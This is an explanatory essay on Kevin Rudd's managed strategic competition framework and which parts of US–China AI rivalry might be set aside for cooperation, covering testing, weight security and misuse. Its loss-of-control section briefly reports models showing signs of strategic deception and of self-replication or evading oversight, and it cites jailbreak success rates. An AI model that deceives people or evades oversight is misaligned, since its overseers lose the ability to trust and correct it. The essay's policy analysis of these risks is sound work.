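# Managed strategic competition as a framework for US–China AI rivalry

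## What managed strategic competition is

Managed strategic competition is a proposal for how the United States and China could stay rivals without going to war. The two governments would agree on a few red lines, acts that must not happen because they would probably lead to military escalation or a shared disaster, and choose some subjects to work on together. In everything else they would compete as hard as they liked, short of violence. Kevin Rudd, a scholar of China and former prime minister of Australia, set out the proposal in 2021 and 2022, before spending three years as Australia's ambassador in Washington under Biden and Trump. He returned to lead the Asia Society in New York in March 2026, according to the Belfer Center's profile *Kevin Rudd*.

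*Short of War*, Rudd's February 2021 article in Foreign Affairs, begins with a forecast that the rivalry would sharpen through the 2020s whatever either side did, but that war was still avoidable. His reasoning is realist in the international relations sense. States seek security by tilting the balance of power their way, which makes other states less secure, and those states respond in kind. Scholars call this a security dilemma. Rudd does not expect to end it, but he wants a few rules that would stop it from producing a war. His model is the set of procedures that Washington and Moscow built after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and he would like Washington and Beijing to have something similar without first going through such a crisis.

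### The three tasks

The first task concerns red lines, which Rudd called "hard limits" in *Short of War*. He proposed that both sides refrain from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Washington would keep strictly to its "one China" policy, under which it has no official relations with Taiwan, and would end high-level visits to Taipei. Beijing would cut back its military manoeuvres in the Taiwan Strait and stop building up and arming islands in the South China Sea. The United States and its allies could reduce their naval operations there only after Beijing took these steps.

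A year later, Rudd had changed the wording. *China and the U.S.*, an excerpt from his book *The Avoidable War* (2022), asks the two governments to agree on "principles and procedures" for handling red lines that one of them might cross inadvertently. Procedures for responding when a line seems to have been crossed are easier to negotiate than limits on what either side may do, because neither side has to concede anything about Taiwan's status to discuss how a crisis there would unfold. In an interview for Axios' *Former Australian PM Kevin Rudd on U.S.-China "managed competition"*, Rudd gave the example of the US national security adviser and his Chinese counterpart talking through how each country would react to a naval blockade of Taiwan, a cyberattack, or the seizure of one of Taiwan's outlying islands. He expected that knowing the other's countermoves in advance would deter both sides.

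The second task is to agree on where full competition is normal. The book lists foreign policy, economic policy, technology and ideology. In the 2021 article, Rudd wrote that the two countries would compete for markets, investment and influence in every region, retaliate when the other closed its market, and campaign worldwide for their rival political systems. If both governments accept open competition in these areas, neither can treat the other's ordinary efforts to get ahead as a breach of the agreement.

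The third task is to define areas of cooperation. Rudd's usual example is climate change. The 2021 list also included nuclear arms control, North Korea's nuclear weapons, debt relief for poor countries and vaccine distribution. Half a sentence covered an agreement on acceptable military uses of artificial intelligence. Both countries lose if they do not work together on these issues. Rudd hoped that cooperation might build some trust over time, but the framework does not depend on it.

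In the 2021 article, each side accepts the other's drive for advantage only after the two have agreed on hard limits. The order matters because a government can tolerate a rival's gains more easily when it has some assurance about how far the rival will go.

### Negotiators, deterrence and the limits of the idea

In 2021 Rudd proposed talks between one trusted representative of the US president and one Chinese counterpart close to Xi Jinping, because only such a channel could produce confidential understandings on the hard limits. *The Avoidable War* assigns the American role to the national security adviser, who coordinates the whole government. The Chinese negotiator would probably be the director of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, or a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, or both. The two would cover the entire relationship, because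 the framework requires somebody to decide which part of it a given subject belongs to, and a trade official or an admiral can bargain only within one part.

The same people would run the arrangement afterwards and deal with any problems. The two texts also differ on how to handle violations. In 2021 Rudd wrote that if either side broke the rules, "all bets are off", though he also expected occasional violations and wanted the two envoys to police them. In the book he is more forgiving, and a suspected breach, such as a cyberattack, goes immediately to the principals on both sides for clarification before anyone escalates further. The later version is better suited to cases where it is not yet clear what happened or who was responsible.

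Managed strategic competition still requires military strength. Each country would rely on its own means of checking the other rather than on trust, and a government that detects a violation needs some way to punish it. Rudd (2024), in *The Impact of US-China Relations on Global Geo-politics, Geo-economics and Climate Change*, a lecture at the University of Glasgow, distinguished deterrence from guardrails. Deterrence reduces the risk of deliberate war and is meant to persuade Xi that the consequences of attacking Taiwan or a US ally would be too severe. Guardrails, such as working telephone lines between the two militaries, reduce the risk of accidental war. He added resilience, the ability of a country's institutions and infrastructure to withstand attacks short of war, and he made deterrence over Taiwan conditional on Taipei not declaring independence.

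Rudd writes in the book that the framework "will not prevent crisis, conflict, or war" and could only make them less likely. It would not stop a premeditated covert attack by a government that had decided to abandon the arrangement, and it assumes that neither side will see an interest in such an attack for the foreseeable future. It is useful for accidents at sea, in the air or in cyberspace, when both governments would rather step back and need a way to do so.

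Each side might accept limits on the rivalry because it expects to grow stronger with time. In *Crisis management*, an article for the state-run China Daily, Rudd (2021) argued that for the Americans, another decade in which to rebuild economic, military and technological power is "no small thing". He conceded that the Chinese could say the same. They cannot both be right that time favours them, but a bargain is possible if both believe it. The argument weakens if either government comes to think that it is about to win outright or fall behind permanently.

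Most of his measures of success were modest. By 2030, the two countries would have avoided a military crisis over Taiwan and a debilitating cyberattack. They would act together against the next pandemic and still be competing openly for the world's support, with the outcome undecided. He also included a more ambitious goal, a convention banning various forms of robotic warfare.

### Where artificial intelligence stood in the original design

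Much of the US–China contest over AI concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Companies train them on huge quantities of text and other data using thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips, and need many more to serve their users. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. This gives the United States leverage over who can obtain them. Since October 2022 it has used export controls, laws that forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without a government licence, to restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Lowy Institute's November 2026 commentary *US-China* counts these controls among the main tools Washington has used to protect its lead in AI.

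Rudd put this whole field under open competition. *The Avoidable War* lists technology among the areas where full competition is normal, and its example is semiconductors, which include AI chips. The book came out some months before the October 2022 chip controls and the release of ChatGPT. On the book's terms, both the controls and China's drive to make its own chips are legitimate competition.

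The 2021 article lists military AI separately, among the areas of cooperation. In *Managed Strategic Competition*, his remarks to a forum of China's Foreign Ministry, Rudd (2021) placed "limitations on AI warfare" alongside nuclear arms control. He divided AI by use, treating weapons as a subject for negotiation and leaving other uses to the market.

Frontier models are harder to sort. A model that can repair a bank's software can also help somebody break into a power grid's control system, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure is one of Rudd's hard limits. An attack that both governments want to rule out may therefore begin with a product they have agreed to compete to build. A serious accident could also happen at a private company, without any government having ordered it, and the company's own government may learn of it late. Rudd's accidents at sea and in the air involve ships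 and aircraft under military command, so an official on the telephone can find out what happened and give an order. To apply the framework to AI, negotiators would have to split the technology heading in the second task and decide which parts to move.

### Three policies it is not

Engagement was US policy for roughly four decades after China began its economic reforms under Deng Xiaoping. Its supporters expected trade and contact to make China more liberal, or at least, as Rudd put it in Glasgow, a "responsible global stakeholder" in an order that the United States and its allies had designed. In *Chinese Chess* (2019), an interview with Octavian Report, Rudd said Washington had formally abandoned the doctrine on the ground that China was not becoming more liberal economically, politically or in its conduct abroad. *Shifting U.S. Perspectives on China* (Monyae and Qin, 2026) describes the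 same shift, from trying to "change China" through globalisation to managing competition. Rudd's framework does not require China's political system to change, and it involves more limited diplomacy than engagement did. In *Beijing hopes for tactical reset with Biden, but prepares for long struggle* (2021), he hoped for a channel for high-level political contact "much narrower in scope" than the broad annual dialogue of the Bush and Obama years. In *Rivals Within Reason?* (2022), he distinguished stabilisation, which he thought possible, from normalisation, which would mean a return to the comprehensive engagement he thought was over.

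A second policy seeks a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the rival can no longer catch up or resist. In AI this means building more capable systems as fast as possible while denying China the chips to follow. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece opposed to the policy, attributes it to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. Managed strategic competition permits much of the same conduct, and Rudd says both countries would keep trying to gain or hold long-term primacy. But those who seek a decisive lead expect winning to make them secure, so they see little benefit in rules that slow the leader. Rudd does not expect either country to win soon, so he relies on rules that have to work while the race is close. The choice between the two policies therefore depends largely on whether a decisive lead in AI is attainable. The Cipher Brief piece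 argues that it is not, because AI improves continuously and no single threshold confers a permanent advantage. It puts the American lead in frontier models at only two to three months despite the export controls. This argument is weaker if AI will soon speed up AI research itself, since a lead of a few months could then grow.

Accommodation means giving the rival some of what it wants in return for calm. The New Indian Express' *Power of two, shadow of three, an order in flux* (2026) describes one form, in which Washington cedes some regional hegemony to Beijing in exchange for stability on global issues. The Tribune's *A new US-China order takes shape* (2026) argues that this is already under way, and points to a downgraded Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) and doubts about US treaty assurances in Asia. Rudd's framework, by contrast, keeps US alliances and deterrence,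 and its concessions are reciprocal. A sceptic could still see some accommodation in the 2021 article's request that Washington end official visits to Taipei. Rudd would answer that he asks Beijing for military restraint in the same passage, and that he wants to preserve the status quo over Taiwan, which is less than Beijing wants.

### The Biden administration's version, and Beijing's

The Biden administration described its China policy in language close to Rudd's, with officials speaking of managing competition responsibly. ChinaFile's *Does America Have an End Game on China?* (2023) lays out the administration's three lines of effort: investing at home, aligning with allies, and competing with China. Only the third was about China itself. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the administration did not expect a "transformative end state" like the collapse of the Soviet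 Union. Rudd makes the same assumption. But the ChinaFile essay objects that competition describes a situation without defining what winning would mean, a complaint that Sullivan and his colleague Kurt Campbell had made themselves before they took office.

The larger difference is that Biden's approach was the policy of one government. Rudd insists that neither country can build his framework alone, because its rules are the ones the two governments negotiate. The United States could restore military contacts, strengthen its alliances and announce its own restraint, and still have no list of red lines shared with China. By mid-2022 Rudd saw the tentative return of political and security talks as an early sign of stabilisation, though he also judged that Biden had largely kept Trump's tough policies.

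Speaking in Glasgow as a scholar and not as ambassador, Rudd said "managed strategic competition" was perhaps the best description of US policy, though Washington used other terms. China had not formally accepted the framework, and Xi offered his own formula of "no conflict, no confrontation, mutual respect and win-win cooperation". Rudd thought that since Xi met Biden in San Francisco in November 2023, both sides had tacitly recognised that they were managing a competition, and China had resumed high-level political and military talks. He called these tactical adjustments and did not know how long they would last.

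Beijing seems to object mainly to the second task. At the Foreign Ministry forum, Rudd likened his idea to the "Three Lists" of the foreign minister, Wang Yi, which covered matters for cooperation, matters for dialogue, and differences to keep under control. Wang had no list of areas for unrestrained competition. That omission matters for technology, where the Biden administration described its controls as a "small yard" with a high fence, meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies. Rudd observed in Glasgow that China objects to any yard, even as it builds its own economic system that is increasingly cut off from market principles.

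China now promotes "constructive strategic stability", a formula the United States accepted at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Xi explains it as mostly cooperation, with competition kept within limits, according to Hindustan Times' *Unwise to ignore what Xi's US visit pageantry masked* (2026). The idea of limits resembles Rudd's, and *Managing Sino-American interdependence* (Xu, 2026) also concludes from the summit that rules must govern competition. But Rudd leaves any subject the negotiators have not listed open to full competition, whereas Xi treats cooperation as the norm and competition as an exception to be contained. Xi's version would give Beijing grounds to call a new chip restriction a breach of the relationship, while an American who followed Rudd would consider it ordinary competition.

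### What Rudd has said in 2026

Rudd has kept the framework through this year's summits and has grown no more optimistic about the rivalry. In November he wrote about the US–China rapprochement in the Indian newspaper The Hindu. The summary on Kevin Rudd's *Media* page says the two countries may manage their tensions, but their strategic competition remains entrenched. Amitabh Mattoo's *The G2 illusion* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes the article, in which Rudd called talk of an emerging "G2", a joint US–Chinese leadership of world affairs, "fanciful" and read China's references to managing "strategic differences" as code for Taiwan. On 12 November he told the annual conference of Caixin, a Chinese business outlet, that US–China stability was still only tactical, according to Caixin's *澳前总理陆克文：中美当前仍是战术性的稳定状态* (2026). Pu (2026), in *Bipolarisation and Olympic-Style Competition in US-China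 Relations*, had already described the diplomatic thaw in March as tactical risk management that left the structural competition intact.

Rudd has been blunt about deterrence. In August he told the Australian broadcaster ABC (2026) that he saw a one-in-three risk over Taiwan, as soon as 2028. In a German interview, ZDFheute's *Rudd fordert Härte gegen China*, he dismissed the hope that a long Socratic dialogue with China's leaders would change their course. He also said that if Europe chose to impose tariffs on Chinese cars, it could calculate the average Chinese subsidy and match it, so that the tariff would be more than mere retaliation. Such a tariff, a hard economic response that carries no military threat, is an example of the second task in practice.

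Rudd now treats AI as an area of both competition and cooperation. He told ZDFheute that Xi regards victory in the techno-industrial race as fundamental to winning the wider contest. The Straits Times' *What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit* reported that, in a public conversation with Singapore's foreign minister in September, he complained that China was building its success on an "unlevel playing field" of state support. When the minister replied that talent and fierce domestic competition also explained China's progress in AI, Rudd accepted that both forces were at work. Yet at an Asia Society event in San Francisco on 6 May, Rudd (2026) still described the relationship as managed strategic competition and said the two countries could collaborate on AI regulation, along with climate change and cancer trials. In 2021 his example had been military AI alone. "AI regulation"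 is much broader and could cover anything from chatbots for children to the training of frontier models, and the two governments have a common interest in only some of it.

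## Which parts of AI would be set aside for cooperation

Under Rudd's framework, negotiators assign every subject to a category, and several people have tried to do that for AI. Most of their lists rest on the claims that some AI accidents and crimes would hurt people in both countries, whichever country built the model, and that some of the knowledge that prevents such harm gives neither government an edge. A subject belongs in the area of cooperation if both claims hold for it. For much of AI, only the claim about harm holds, which leaves the two governments with a common problem that they cannot safely discuss in detail.

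### The case for taking anything out of the competition

Christina Knight and Scott Singer make the argument about shared harm in the Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). One person with a capable model might design a pathogen or attack a hospital network from either country or a third. They add that Chinese models are easier to abuse. In US government research, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which anyone can download, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. When researchers used standard jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety rules, it gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American models. The US government has an interest in that result, and the model is no longer new. But if the figures are even roughly right, the safety of an American hospital depends partly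 on how carefully a Chinese company tests its products, so Washington has a selfish reason to want that testing to improve.

Sharing harmless knowledge has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental detonation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

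AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the systems they make safe than nuclear safety techniques are. Knowing how a permissive action link locks a nuclear weapon does not help anyone build a better bomb. Bucknall and colleagues give the contrasting example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models safer and also makes them perform better, so a laboratory that taught it to a rival would also be helping to improve the rival's product.

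Knight and Singer also cite the example of gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, and scientists around the world condemned him. The Chinese government punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of inheritable genes and set up a national ethics committee, so many of its rules now match European and American ones, at least on paper. The episode shows that China will adopt a safety norm from abroad when doing so serves its own interests. It is weaker evidence about AI, because neither government thought edited babies would affect the balance of power.

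### The proposals

Sullivan and his colleagues in the Biden administration opened the subject by putting AI on the agenda of the 2023 summit between Biden and Xi, and they held official talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The administration kept its chip controls in force throughout. It practiced managed competition by discussing AI risk with China while continuing to compete over AI technology.

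China did not accept that separation in Geneva. Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the mismatch between the delegations, as do Knight and Singer. They recommend that both sides send technical experts. But Beijing may have chosen its delegation deliberately. If Chinese leaders see the chip controls as the main AI problem between the two countries, changing who attends will not keep the controls off the agenda.

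In July 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, MacCarthy and Schonander called for regular meetings between specialists from government agencies. The specialists would share information, plans and research on a short list of risks, namely AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code, that could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander insist that the exchange should not be a negotiation. They want it to be "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that each government adopts a safety measure because it thinks the measure sensible and doesn't make its own conduct conditional on the other's. In their view, the 2024 nuclear statement came about this way, since each president already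 favoured human control and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so.

The framework would keep Chinese access to the most capable American models out of the talks and handle chip controls separately. American officials would not use the talks to press China to give up open-source models, which users can download, alter and run for themselves, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. Red lines and limits on releasing models might be discussed later, once the two governments have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

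Two analysts whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite expect more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He would also tighten chip controls, which he considers compatible with such agreements. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the dialogue could become a way of managing crises, with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. The argument for going further is that an exchange of best practices leaves developers free to make dangerous releases. But the Geneva talks broke down over much less, which is a reason for modest aims.

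Knight and Singer propose that the two countries cooperate on methods for finding dangers in a model but keep their findings to themselves. The countries would also discuss safeguards that sit outside a model, such as content filters and restrictions on use, but exclude anything that requires access to its inner workings. Knight and Singer also expect China to build more capacity of its own, since the usefulness of an exchange depends on the technical work each side contributes. They suggest involving researchers close to government, for example from the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Britain's AI Security Institute could talk to each side when relations between them are bad.

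Chinese domestic policy now covers some of the risks that could go on a common list. For years Chinese regulators focused on content security, which means stopping AI systems from producing politically unwelcome material. According to Knight and Singer, an official safety framework published in September 2025 also covers AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, systems that replicate themselves beyond human control, and the spread of misuse through open-source models. Beijing has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which would be much broader than the narrow bilateral exchange that American writers prefer. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep that proposal separate.

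### Bessent's speech

The Trump administration's position comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, he announced a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters, 2026). In the same interview, he said that the United States had to keep its lead in AI and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

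Bessent described a broader agenda for the bilateral AI talks on 10 November, ahead of the Shenzhen summit, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The United States calls the talks, announced in September, the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while China calls them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, and he told his audience to "harbor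 no illusions" about their differences.

The speech contained no promise to slow down. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* pairs it with a CBS interview from a few days earlier, in which Trump said he did not mind guardrails but would not accept rules that left the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. An exchange of testing methods is about the most a government can offer while holding that view, because it commits nobody to delay anything. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, committed Beijing to equally little when he told the same gathering that cooperation might not solve every problem but that none could be solved without it.

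Bessent described the AI dialogue alongside two new economic bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade's work includes lowering tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Separate bodies suit Rudd's framework because a dispute over soybeans need not interrupt talks on model testing. But one official speaks for all three, so he could trade a concession in one for something in another. Rudd wanted negotiators with that breadth, while MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks protected from such bargains.

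Bessent left room for the list to grow, saying that the need to manage new kinds of risk will increase as the technology advances. Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in major military decisions, in remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Such an understanding is a red line and needs different mechanisms from a technical exchange.

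| Proposal | Would cooperate on | Would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Biden administration, 2023–24 | Official talks on AI risk; human control of nuclear decisions | Chip controls, which it kept in force |
| Knight and Singer | How to organise tests; safeguards outside the model | Test findings, ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, model internals |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Assessing and reducing cyber, weapons and reliability risks | Chip controls, pressure on open models, access to US models, binding limits |
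| Chris McGuire | Safety agreements with some limits on both countries | Chip controls, which he would tighten |
| Paul Triolo | Red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and non-state use | Arms control; access to US models, which he considers politically impossible |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Testing before release, human judgment in command, an incident channel | Any commitment to slow development |

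### Where the two countries agree, and what an exchange would give away

These proposals assume that Chinese and American institutions worry about the same things. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, checked that assumption by comparing documents from both countries. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations to focus on what institutions tell domestic audiences. Researchers fluent in both languages read the texts line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy each one discussed. Two authors then graded each overlap as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

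The overlap was strong on two risks (unreliable systems and users being unable to find out how a system works) and two policies (using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, academics and officials together). It was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, model evaluations and adversarial testing, which make up the diplomats' lists. It was weak on privacy, liability, disclosure rules and controls on inputs such as data and computing power.

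So agreement was strongest on problems where the two countries least need each other's help. If a chatbot gives customers in Shanghai bad advice, a Chinese regulator can deal with it without Washington's help. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves say that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. Their evidence is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, with a prominent source being Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded.

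Their recommendations assign each subject to a forum by sensitivity. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that bear on national security, with a subgroup on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products and avoid security issues. Companies would work on labelling AI-generated content. Newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power, would go to Track 2 dialogues, in which scientists, former officials and others outside government hold talks that governments may follow. This is more practical than a single dialogue covering everything, because a dispute in the sensitive forum would not disrupt the others.

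Bucknall and colleagues approached the matter from the side of risk. They identified four ways in which a country could lose by cooperating on safety research. The work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere. It might help the rival more than oneself. It might expose secrets about something else, such as the defences of a power grid. Or it might give the rival an opening for sabotage, for instance a hidden backdoor in software that the two wrote together. They then rated four fields of research against these dangers:

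| Field | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opens the way to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

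Protocols are best suited to cooperation because writing them mostly means codifying what both sides already know. Verification methods, which are ways of proving a claim about an AI system or a data centre, are nearly as suitable because the parties can limit the proof to properties they have agreed to disclose. Shared infrastructure and evaluations are less suitable. Computers bought for safety research will also run other research, and testing for a dangerous skill requires expert knowledge of that skill.

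The ratings are specialists' judgements, not measurements, and the paper does not weigh the benefits of cooperation. They also date from April 2025. A year later Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. The record of a cyber evaluation of such a model may contain working attacks on real systems, so "moderate" looks too low a rating for the secrets it could expose. The American proposals are also less independent of one another than they look. Singer and Siddiqui both helped write the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so some of the agreement among these works comes from shared authorship.

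### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Neither government wants AI to help terrorists make a pathogen. For biology, the most concrete thing they could exchange is the design of what Knight and Singer call wet-lab proxy studies. In these studies, researchers with different levels of skill work in a secure laboratory with a model's guidance. The organisers measure whether they perform a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure faster or more accurately than with published literature alone. The two countries could compare their security rules for such laboratories and their choice of stand-ins. They would withhold the techniques testers use to get help out of a model and the specific biological knowledge that would make its help dangerous.

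China would learn more from this exchange. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read, a think tank under China's industry ministry listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, next to gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order focused instead on how much a model adds to what someone could already do with the internet. A model might pass a content check by refusing to discuss a named poison and still lead a patient user through the steps of making it. A 2024 Chinese standard mentioned AI's use in creating chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft omitted the reference.

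Chinese practice has changed since then. Knight and Singer report that in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models across seven areas of severe risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. The United States would benefit from further change because Chinese models are available worldwide, and a terrorist looking for help will choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

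Open-source release complicates cooperation in this domain. Bessent's aim in May was to stop non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models, and almost all Chinese models are open source. Once someone has downloaded one, the developer cannot stop them from removing its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander call this an unsolved technical problem and want the two countries to work on it together, but they also want Washington not to ask China to restrict releases. Until researchers find safeguards that survive tampering, the only reliable way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is not to release it openly. A dialogue that rules out asking for this can give Chinese developers better information, but still leaves the decision to them.

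Cyber misuse is harder to set aside for cooperation than biology because governments routinely break into each other's networks. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He had announced an exchange about testing them ten days earlier. The two positions are compatible, but they show how little an official would want to reveal about his country's cyber testing.

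### Testing models before release

Every specialist proposal for the AI talks includes some form of testing, and Bessent put it at the top of the agenda in his speech. The basic method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safety controls to find where they fail. Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries discuss how to set up these exercises and run them on a larger scale, for example by having other language models carry out the attacks. Another topic is how to test models after developers have built them into programs that write code or browse the web, where new weaknesses appear.

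Some of this material is already public. Britain's AI Security Institute offers a testing platform called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has one called Moonshot. Bucknall and colleagues judge that high-level frameworks like these carry little risk for those who share them. They also see value in joint work on making tests trustworthy. A model trained on the test questions will score too high, which is a problem for Chinese and American testers alike. Safeguards can also work differently across languages, and each country has speakers and cultural knowledge that would help the other find gaps.

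Sharing evaluation methods is risky partly because they involve elicitation, which means getting the best possible performance out of a model. Testers need elicitation because a weak attempt could make a dangerous model look safe, and developers need it for commercial reasons. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers to many kinds of problem. Bucknall and colleagues note that this instruction is valuable in evaluations and that developers now include it in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A tester who shared a new technique of this kind with a rival would also be helping the rival improve its products. Even sharing only a scoring method can be risky, since anyone trying to build a dangerous capability could use the score to track their progress.

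American laboratories have more of these techniques, so they have more to lose from a careless conversation. The United States would give advice in exchange for better-tested Chinese models, but it would benefit only if Chinese companies acted on the advice. This makes McGuire's wish for binding limits easier to understand. Knight and Singer try to limit what the United States gives away by restricting what testers say.

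### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers its training produces. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model on their own computers and remove the safeguards its developer added before release. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about such theft in both countries. Biden's order required American developers to report how they protected the weights of powerful models, and Chinese laboratories had raised the possibility of model theft in a 2021 industry report.

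Bucknall and colleagues propose joint work on general standards for securing model weights, such as cryptographic methods designed for very large models, specifications for tamper-resistant hardware, and ways for an outsider to confirm that a laboratory has adequate protection without seeing the weights. The discussions cannot cover the defenses of any particular laboratory. Countries have cooperated this way before, agreeing on cryptographic standards through the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own implementations secret.

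Better security for model weights would mainly protect American companies, because most Chinese developers publish their weights and so have none to steal. It could also benefit Beijing by keeping a gang from using a stolen American model to attack Chinese banks. Siddiqui and colleagues would frame the subject around non-state actors with serious cyber skills, because both governments fear them. However, security that stops a skilled gang also hinders an intelligence service, and each government has to assume that the other's spies are among the likely thieves. A state that hoped to steal weights would have a reason to join the talks and steer them toward weak standards, or simply to learn how its targets think about defence.

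Such standards would also not address Washington's loudest complaint, which accuses Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires only access to the stronger model's output, so even perfect security for its weights would not prevent it.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' authority in a way they cannot promptly stop. The two governments acknowledged a version of this danger when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain in 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the declaration's warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Scientists from both countries went further in 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series, where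 they spoke of catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes.

When Siddiqui and colleagues gathered their documents, they found limited official Chinese concern about models that replicate themselves or evade human oversight. Americans discussed these risks far more. The 2025 Chinese framework now covers self-replication, and the Shanghai AI Lab's tests showed signs that several models would deceive people strategically.

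Much of the research crosses the border without government help. Since 2017 Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety, according to data that Bucknall and colleagues present, although most American papers have no foreign author. Officials could do a good deal for cooperation in this domain simply by leaving existing contacts alone.

The proposals disagree about what governments should add. MacCarthy and Schonander would have governments discuss alignment, the effort to make a model do what its makers and users intend, and techniques for keeping a model inside a safe environment. Knight and Singer would exclude any method that depends on a model's inner workings, which rules out much of alignment, since developers build it in during training. They have reason to be cautious, because a model that follows instructions more dependably is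 less likely to run out of control but also more useful for ordinary work and cyberwar. Containment and monitoring are easier to share because they operate outside the model. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation on testing monitoring systems avoids the main risks of testing the models themselves.

An internal technique might also qualify. If one country found a method that reliably stopped a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, it might want its rival to have the method too, provided that sharing it revealed nothing of commercial or military value. The logic is the same as with the permissive action link. Nobody has such a method yet, and whoever finds one will have to judge, probably in a hurry, how much else it would reveal.

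Each side can also act on safety without exchanging knowledge. In 2023, for example, the scientists' dialogue called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A competitor might spend that money on capabilities instead, so a company would want to know that its rivals were making the same commitment.

### A shared test for cyber misuse

Suppose the two governments want a common test of whether a model would help a moderately skilled criminal break into a hospital's network. The testers build an imitation network, give the model to volunteers, and score how far they get compared with volunteers who have only ordinary tools. Whether this test belongs in the area of cooperation depends on whether both countries face the harm, whether the exchange strengthens the rival, whether each side can check the other's conduct, and whether either side loses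 by going first.

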